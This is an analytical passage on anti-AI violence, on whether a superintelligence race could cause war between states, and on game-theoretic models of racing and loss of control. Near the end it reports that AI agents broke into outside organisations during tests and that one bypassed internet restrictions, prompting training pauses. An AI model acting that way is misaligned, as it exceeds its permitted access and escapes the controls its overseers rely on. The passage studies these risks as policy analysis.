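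Four days before the attack on Altman's home, a gunman fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. A note read "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre that residents opposed because of pollution and its use of water and electricity. Police have reported no arrest, so the only evidence of the motive is the note, which is unrelated to the question of which species should dominate the Earth.

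Threats are much more common than attacks. A CNN investigation, described in ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*, found over 100 police reports connected with data centres in about a year, including some 70 cases of alleged threats, intimidation or planned attacks. Very few led to violence, according to World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳*. Vandalism has been more common than violence. By early September 2026, vandals had destroyed more than 240 number-plate cameras that use AI, and that month protesters ransacked an AI laboratory, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*.

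Researchers disagree about how violence against technology will develop. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, argues that it is accelerating and that opposition to AI has become a worldview that can cause violence on its own. Her examples include a foiled plot in June to attack a martial-arts event at the White House with explosive drones, in which data centres were one grievance among several. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article from a research network on extremism, cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The finding is worth taking seriously, but saying in a survey that violence can be justified is very different from committing it.

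*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is probably the most careful assessment. According to Exame's summary of it, both April attacks count as terrorism, but nobody died, the attackers had no known links, and there was no sign of an organisation or of a campaign in which one attacker inspires the next. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, objects in an AFP report in The Straits Times that "lone wolves" is still a misleading name for such attackers, because they belong to online communities. He is right that few people radicalise entirely alone, but an online community can't hold territory as an army can.

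If 73% of American adults worry about human survival, nearly 200 million people share that worry, and two attacks with intent to kill are very few by comparison. So although fear of AI may be necessary for this kind of violence, it is far from sufficient.

Some critics blame the warnings themselves. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter on hostility towards AI, says in the AFP report in The Straits Times that talk of extinction radicalised Moreno-Gama. The same charge could be made against de Garis, who told audiences for years that billions would die. In The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026), the terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage instead blames executives who present a disruptive future as inevitable. Either kind of rhetoric could push a desperate person towards violence. Whether the warnings are true is a separate question,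 and keeping quiet about a real danger would also do harm.

### What a civil war would need

Researchers commonly count an internal conflict as a war when fighting between a government and an organised group kills at least 1,000 people in a year. The attacks of April 2026 killed nobody, so they fell far short of that threshold, and more anger alone would not lead to a war. James Fearon and David Laitin compared civil wars from 1945 to 1999 and found that grievances did not predict well where they started. Poverty, political instability, rough terrain and large populations were better predictors, because these conditions help a small band of rebels recruit fighters and survive a government's attempts to destroy it.

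Other scholars, among them Lars-Erik Cederman, think Fearon and Laitin underrated grievances, and have shown that rebellion is more common where an ethnic group is shut out of power. This supports de Garis's prediction of war only a little, because Terrans are defined by an opinion, which a person can change without leaving a family, a language or a home region. Terrans and Cosmists would also live in the same streets, which would make it hard for either side to hold territory.

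The opponents of AI in the United States lack nearly everything rebels usually need. They have no armed organisation, no commanders, no safe territory and no foreign sponsor, and they face one of the world's most powerful states. A coup of the kind de Garis describes would also require support from part of the army, and no part of it has taken their side.

Opponents also have peaceful ways to win. More than 500 American towns restrict data centre construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*, and in June fourteen states were considering a temporary halt, as Abrams reports. People who can block a data centre by voting have little reason to burn it down. The Cold War campaigns against nuclear weapons and nuclear power were also about human survival, and they remained mostly peaceful for decades.

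Those peaceful routes could close. McCabe's study, as Exame describes it, uses South Africa as an example. After police shot protesters at Sharpeville in 1960 and the government banned the African National Congress, some of its members decided that peaceful politics had become impossible, and in 1961 they formed an armed wing that sabotaged government targets. A similar turn to violence is conceivable if governments ignore large majorities on AI, or treat lawful opponents as terrorists, while the machines become visibly more dangerous. The National reports that Veilleux-Lepage and Lubrano both warned against confusing organised opposition with extremism. Even in South Africa, the turn to violence led to a long campaign of sabotage and guerrilla attacks rather than millions of deaths.

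The most defensible version of de Garis's claim is therefore much weaker than his own. Fear of superior machines can already drive a few people to attempt murder, and more will probably try if machines improve quickly and politicians do not respond. Such people could kill on the scale of a war only if they obtained something like an engineered virus, and those who want to save humanity from extinction have a reason not to release one. Extremists who want to bring down industrial society may be more willing to do so.

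His argument about the deadline is stronger when applied to a state, because a government that shared the Terrans' fear would already have the army, money and chain of command that the Terrans themselves lack.

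## Could a race to superintelligence start a war between states?

De Garis's Terrans fear that a superintelligence will escape control and kill everybody. A government has the same reason to fear a rival's superintelligence, and it also has to worry that the machine will do exactly what the rival tells it to.

Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first (both quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). People who talk this way believe that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If governments believe this, a state that has fallen behind has a reason to attack before the leading state finishes.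 Political scientists have a theory of when states act on such reasons.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it won. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side on average, and the remaining 0.2 is lost. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 0.4, such as an equal split, so a war between them needs an explanation.

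In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why states might fight even when a deal would leave both better off. They may disagree about who would win, because each hides its weaknesses and exaggerates its strengths. What they are fighting over may be hard to divide, though Fearon thought states could usually get round this by trading something else. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which one side cannot trust the other to keep the deal.

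Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power produces the commitment problem in many kinds of conflict. A rising state can promise to share the prize in future, but it will then be strong enough to demand everything, and no court can enforce the promise. It can reliably offer only a bigger share today. Many historians think fear of such a shift influenced Germany in 1914, when its generals expected Russia's army and railways to be too strong for them by about 1917.

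### A worked example

Suppose now that the two states divide the prize again in every period, and that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage in the next period and keep it. If the declining state fights today, the war settles the division permanently, and the state gets 0.4 in every period. If it keeps the peace, it gets at most the whole prize today and nothing later.

The discount factor, d, measures how much a state values the next period compared with the present one. It lies between 0 and 1. War is worth

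0.4 + 0.4d + 0.4d² + … = 0.4/(1 − d),

and peace is worth at most 1. The declining state therefore fights if 0.4/(1 − d) is greater than 1, which is true whenever d is above 0.6. With d at 0.9, war is worth 4, so the rising state could hand over the entire prize today and still not prevent an attack.

War is much harder to avoid when power shifts quickly. If leaders value each year at 95% of the year before, the discount factor over ten years is 0.95^10, or about 0.6. A rising state that needs more than ten years to reach dominance could in principle keep the peace by giving its rival the whole prize until then, but if it needs only two or three years, even that would not be enough.

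The cost of war matters just as much. If war costs 0.5 or more, fighting is worth zero or less to the declining state, so it never attacks, however highly it values the future. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and an all-out war between them would cost far more than half the value of anything they could be fighting over, so on these figures the declining state would submit. Anyone who argues that one nuclear power might start a preventive war against another therefore has to explain how the attacker could expect to keep the cost down.

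### Why racing might invite an attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to a race between the United States and China. They assume, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They borrow this assumption from people who want the United States to race, along with the assumption that governments act rationally and understand what is at stake. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces, they argue, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. Those states might then attack data centres or chip factories, and would have to do so before the project was complete because no defence would work afterwards.

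Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there is nobody to race against. The leading state might keep its project secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, which requires a race so close that the leader has no time for safety. Spying wouldn't prevent this risk either, because if rivals can steal the research, they keep up and the leader gains little, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

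To limit its losses, a rival might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, in the hope that the United States would not respond with its full arsenal. In the worked example, a limited attack is worth 0.4 in every period, as before, and escalation to full nuclear war is worth 0 to the attacker. With d at 0.9, attacking beats peace as long as the chance of escalation is below 75%. This figure is far too high because it rests on the assumption that nuclear war is no worse than domination by a rival. If nuclear war has a value of −20 instead, attacking beats peace only if the chance of escalation is below 12.5%.

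Katzke and Futerman treat an unequal peace and the loss of every large city as similar threats, which makes attack look more rational than it would to a leader who preferred the unequal peace. They also cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which states that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. The players' own families were not at risk, so their choices are weak evidence of what a real government would do. Still, Katzke and Futerman's argument works well against its intended target, because anyone who believes that superintelligence would make its owner all-powerful cannot also assume that everyone else will wait quietly for it.

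### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agree that rivals would not wait, but they think the threat of interference could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which any nuclear attack would have led to the attacker's own destruction. Under MAIM, a state holds back from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

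Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks.

| Step | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' messages and watches their facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Steals models, spoils training runs, makes chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deletes code, or shuts down data centres and power plants |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or the power plants that supply them |
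| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres, or threatens targets unrelated to AI |

They consider it impractical to defend data centres against sabotage. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. They want governments to make clear in advance what each step of the escalation ladder involves, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. They also want large data centres built far from cities, and inspections to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI.

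Sabotage fits the bargaining theory well in one respect, since the attacker might lose far less than 0.5. But it usually delays a project without ending it, so the attacker has to keep doing it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. They also point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives saboteurs good cover. But a developer who blames a software fault has no reason to be deterred. Deterrence therefore requires a public threat, even if the sabotage is secret, and publicly threatening to damage another country's most valuable industry is provocative.

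Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats several objections that he and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND made earlier. He thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that moved fast enough might also reach superintelligence first and then prevent the attack. If both governments did adopt the doctrine, Mazarr expects them to watch each other with near-paranoia.

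Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly answer that a saboteur doesn't need to hit hundreds of targets. They think missiles are probably unnecessary, because hackers could ruin the few training runs that matter. But the attacker would then have to know which runs those are, so Mazarr's doubts about intelligence gathering apply even more strongly.

His argument about the Cold War is stronger. Mutual assured destruction was stable because each side could retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless. MAIM would depend on both sides being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that mutual vulnerability helped to restrain the superpowers, and they cite the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. But the treaty preserved each side's vulnerability to retaliation, so it gives little support to a system of pre-emptive sabotage.

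Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse, conceal and protect their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, however fast AI progresses. The two camps disagree most sharply about protecting data centres. Mazarr thinks good protection removes the temptation to strike, but Hendrycks and colleagues think even a rumour that a rival is fortifying its data centres could suggest that it is about to make a bid for dominance. Both effects are plausible, and a state that sees a rival fortifying its data centres cannot tell whether the aim is defence or dominance.

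They disagree partly because they expect superintelligence to arrive at different speeds. Mazarr thinks it will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment will give a state overwhelming power. In the worked example, a slow shift leaves time for compensation. If superintelligence arrives faster than he expects, resilience will still reduce the damage from an attack, but it will not remove the reason to attack.

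### Would nuclear weapons still protect the weaker side?

The worked example also assumes that the declining state ends up with nothing. If that state has nuclear weapons, its rival would have to destroy nearly all of them in one strike or stop nearly all of them in flight. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could do either, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

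A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the operation against the real target. Fearon does not see how any machine could reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could make the strike even harder with decoys and random movements. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal. Even against a perfect missile defence, a state could smuggle warheads in by land or sea, and Fearon observes that governments have had little success in stopping drugs from being smuggled.

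He uses North Korea to show how much protection a small arsenal provides. Its economy is tiny and it has 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, the larger side usually won wars between great powers. Conflicts between nuclear powers depend more on which side will accept a higher risk of nuclear escalation, so the side that cares more about the outcome may prevail over a stronger opponent.

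To include this in the model, let r be the share of the prize that the declining state's nuclear weapons still protect after the shift. With d at 0.9, peace is worth up to 1 + 9r and war is still worth 4, so the state attacks only if r is below one third. If Fearon is right, r is close to 1 for the things a government cares about most, such as its own survival, and preventive war would be foolish.

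Rendall and colleagues take Fearon's case seriously but are not convinced. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison weakens any claim of certainty, but it gives no reason to expect a particular breakthrough. Fearon's objections concern physical equipment and missing information, which greater intelligence does not automatically supply. How far intelligence could overcome such limits is a broader question about superintelligence. For a war between states, it may be enough that Fearon's countermeasures are already available.

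Countermeasures such as hiding nuclear weapons in other countries' ports would be dangerous even if they preserved deterrence. Fearon acknowledges that an arms race to restore deterrence would bring risks. He thinks a calculated first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which the race might lead to war. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one. The theory suggests this is because a state that already has AGI may be much stronger than its rival for a short time, and would lose less by attacking then than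 by attacking later, whereas a state that is behind has to attack a rival at least as strong as itself over an AGI that does not yet exist.

On Burdette and Demelash's analysis, the country in the lead may be the more likely attacker, which is uncomfortable for Americans who want a clear lead. Most discussions of preventive war instead imagine China attacking a leading United States.

Past cases suggest that states do carry out preventive attacks, but much more readily against opponents who cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. None of those three countries had nuclear weapons. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had a nuclear monopoly that it was certain to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist,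 proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack.

Rendall and colleagues add that leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and that it is hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think a similar gamble would be most likely if a rival's systems were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. However, the crisis also shows that such a dispute can be settled without war. Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

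Much depends on what leaders believe, as Karl Mueller emphasises in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A disarming strike that is technically impossible could still cause a war if the other side expects it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) says America's rivals might be unsure whether AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy their independence. Suppose the two states would keep dividing the prize equally if the feared shift never came. With d at 0.9, and the rising state offering everything today, the declining state attacks only if it puts the chance of total loss above one in three. If its leaders give each of the three propositions a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance of total loss is one in eight and they don't attack. If they give each a 70% chance,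 it is 34%, which is just high enough for them to attack.

So a fairly small change in opinion could matter more than any change in weapons. Drawing on *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the RAND paper, the AI research newsletter Import AI warns that experts might increase the chance of an attack by explaining to governments how powerful AI may become. Few people would defend keeping governments ignorant instead, and doing so would fail anyway once AI became impressive enough.

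Direct evidence about how governments would behave is scarce. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has received relatively little rigorous study. RAND runs role-playing exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play senior American officials advising the president on an AI crisis. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such simulations. They can reveal what confuses American officials under pressure, but not how often two governments would end up at war, because all the participants play members of one government.

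### Taiwan, faster crises and automated command

The race could also contribute to a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. A desperate Chinese government might find a blockade or invasion attractive because it would slow American AI development without an attack on American soil. But China also depends on Taiwan's electronics industry. Its reasons for wanting the island are much older than the AI boom, so AI would probably not be its main motive.

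Better AI could also change how wars are fought. Fearon writes that improved targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, since American bases in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to missiles. In general, though, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to move and expose themselves, and better sensors make exposure more dangerous.

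During a crisis, AI may leave leaders with less time to think and far more information to absorb. A government can photograph a rival's missiles and aircraft from space, but it can only guess how good the rival's AI is. Both sides may therefore believe they would win. This is the problem of hidden strength from Fearon's 1995 article. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces.

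Fearon draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same possibility. Leaders who suspect that their systems may fail when needed should be more reluctant to start anything complicated. Both effects are real, and which one dominates depends on whether leaders know how vulnerable they are. They are more likely to be reckless if their systems have been penetrated and they don't suspect it.

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the greatest danger is a long period when states cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI. She suggests that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks in his chapter that speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners. Bargaining theory partly supports both views, since openness would reduce disagreements about who is ahead, but a faster shift in power would make the commitment problem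 worse.

A government short of time might let machines make part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "dead hand", to help launch its missiles after an attack had killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues regard it as a precedent, and think a weaker state losing ground might be tempted to automate further. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but governments can easily give such assurances without others being able to check them reliably.

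It is unclear whether automation would make war more likely. A machine doesn't panic, and Rendall and colleagues grant that it might make more rational decisions. But in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that AI is well suited to this kind of judgement about what an enemy would plausibly do. He thinks a machine programmed to assume a rational opponent might have made mistakes during the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

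### What talks between the United States and China could achieve

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments plan a further exchange by November. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The different names may just be diplomacy, but they are consistent with the view of Rendall and colleagues that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and that Americans have done much to create the story of a race.

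An incident channel could be useful even if the two sides agree on nothing else. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would need to know whether the American government had sent it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after messages between them had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. Such a channel helps to clear up misunderstandings, but it does much less to prevent a war over a shift in power that both sides understand.

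Patell and Guest explain why promises of restraint are hard to believe in that situation. A promise is most believable when breaking it would hurt the state that made it, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not care about its reputation or about losing sums of money that seem large today. Its intentions may also change as new leaders take office or existing ones come to want more power. They suggest changes that would make domination harder, such as building respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern military AI. They admit that it would be very hard to reassure a rival that was certain of American dominance, though one with ordinary doubts about this would need much less reassurance.

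Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, because they think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back provided that the other does too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, then holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above one ninth, so even a deeply suspicious government should hold back.

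That encouraging result depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10, a number Katzke and Futerman chose for illustration. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each government would need to be more than 50% confident in the other. A government that expected to control its superintelligence and dominate the world might value racing alone above mutual restraint, which would turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also models the race as a series of games and finds that shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. In both analyses, cooperation becomes easier when the leaders fear superintelligence itself as well as each other.

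States would need inspections to be confident that rivals were keeping an arms control agreement, and experts disagree about whether inspections could work. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and could remain separate from the rest of the economy, as in past cases where arms control succeeded. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think military and civilian AI are so similar and so closely connected that inspectors would have to see a country's most valuable secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable.

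Inspection is easier while the most advanced training needs huge data centres, which satellites can see. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so an agreement that relies on counting large data centres would work only for a limited time.

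## Does racing make loss of control more likely?

A race to superintelligence could also end in disaster without a war. Testing a new system and fixing its faults take time and computing power that a developer could spend on making the system more capable. If a rival is close behind, a developer that takes a few extra months over this work may lose its lead. Each competitor may therefore take risks that it would refuse if it had no rivals, until one of them builds a machine it can't control.

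### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this worry into a model that researchers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and some maximum µ. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0, which means no precautions at all, and 1, which means complete safety. The team with the highest value of

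c − s

wins the race. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds safely, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

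If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, talent can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution. When neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both expect an even chance of winning. A team that lowered its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55%, but any win would carry a 10% chance of disaster. Its chance of winning without a disaster would therefore fall from 50% to about 49.5%, so lowering safety isn't worthwhile. Both teams take full precautions, and the risk is zero.

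If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then in equilibrium each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.5 will probably lose if it is careful, so it cuts its safety level to 0.25. A team with a capability near 2 expects to win anyway, so it keeps nearly all its precautions. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chance of disaster is one third.

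If both teams know both capabilities, the risk rises to 42%. The leader now sets its safety level equal to its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it has to cut its safety to 0.3, because at any higher level the other team could overtake it without dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster is then 70%. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can maintain complete safety.

The same formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

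| Competitors | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more competitors both increase the danger here, as most people would expect. But when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, extra teams make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be a very capable team that doesn't need to take risks.

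In this model, the most capable team always wins, even though it is never the least careful. The danger comes from the precautions it gives up to stay ahead.

### When information helps

There is some experimental evidence that people gamble when they know they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race in which an unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps and a safe one only 1. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they had fallen behind, or when their opponent had just chosen it. But this finding was exploratory, made after the data had failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. The penalty for unsafe choices also fell only on the player who made them, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would act if a gamble could kill everyone.

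Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to the others. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. The chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the leading system is ahead of safety research. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last.

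In their model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide a new system until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break an informal truce. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that when the danger is high, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, but poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will quit first.

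Learning how capable a rival is can encourage risk-taking, while seeing what the rival is doing can make restraint possible. It is hard to provide only the second kind of information, because an inspector who can tell whether a company has slowed down will usually also learn how far it has got.

### Why the models disagree about a pause

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, model two countries that choose between ordinary and accelerated development. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival if

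(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the left side is 2. If c is 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma: both countries race and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. If c is 3, it is a trust dilemma. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, even if c is 100, because it will lose the 100 either way.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries benefit from ordinary progress in the meantime. If these benefits are larger under restraint, cooperation is easier while AGI seems distant. As AGI gets closer, the benefits matter less and the prize for winning matters more. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, it therefore becomes hardest to escape when the danger is greatest.

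*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this logic further. If the chance of total loss is the same whether or not a competitor waits, even a very high chance gives it no reason to stop.

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful result. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, so they have a stake in the answer. In their model, a state either pauses, which makes its system completely safe, or races with a 15% risk of disaster. Only the winner's choice affects the risk. A state that pauses may still win, and then there is no disaster.

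They also allow disaster to be far worse than defeat. Let C be the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1. For two equally capable states, their formulas give the lowest values of C at which pausing pays:

| Type of race | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, luck matters little | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
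| Smaller prize, luck matters little | 0.8 | 5.9 |

One state always wins in Roussel and colleagues' equations, so the luck variable is better described as luck than as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, which is how they describe it.

Unequal races can be less stable. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states pause, luck matters little, and C is 2.5. The leader then does best to pause whatever its rival does, but the rival does best to race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

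Two assumptions account for most of the disagreement. The first is how much worse disaster is than defeat. Armstrong and colleagues treat the two as equally bad when enmity is 1, so a losing team has nothing to lose by risking disaster. If disaster scored −1.5 instead of 0, the five ignorant teams in the first table would take full precautions, and the risk would fall from 60% to zero. Most people would surely consider human extinction much worse than a rival's success, so the original scoring probably exaggerates the pressure to take risks.

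The second assumption concerns whether one side's caution makes anybody safer while the other side races. It doesn't in the RAND model, where one reckless country is enough to cause the full harm, but it does in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a cautious winner ends the race. Neither assumption is quite realistic. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence. If two reckless projects each had an independent 15% chance of causing disaster, the combined chance would be about 28%, and stopping one of them would cut it to 15%. A lone pause would then reduce the risk, though much less than a joint one.

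### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the case Armstrong and colleagues model in which every team knows every other team's capabilities, and the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows.

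Yet in August both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work after their systems had broken into outside organisations during tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

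The August pauses count against the bleakest models, in which nobody slows down while a rival is racing. But a company whose software attacks outsiders faces investigations and may lose customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop for a while. The pauses also lasted only weeks and covered only part of each company's work. They are therefore poor evidence that a company would give up its lead to reduce a danger that everyone shares.

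Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one laboratory could reduce the risk by slowing down alone. He starts from three laboratories that each spend half their computing power on making AI more capable, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one of them almost stops this research, the others cut their share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that binds all three lowers the risk to 6%, but stretches the last stage of development from 18 months to 69. The 75% comes from an illustrative scenario, not a measurement, so the comparison is more useful than the figures themselves. It suggests that restraint by one laboratory reduces the risk about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

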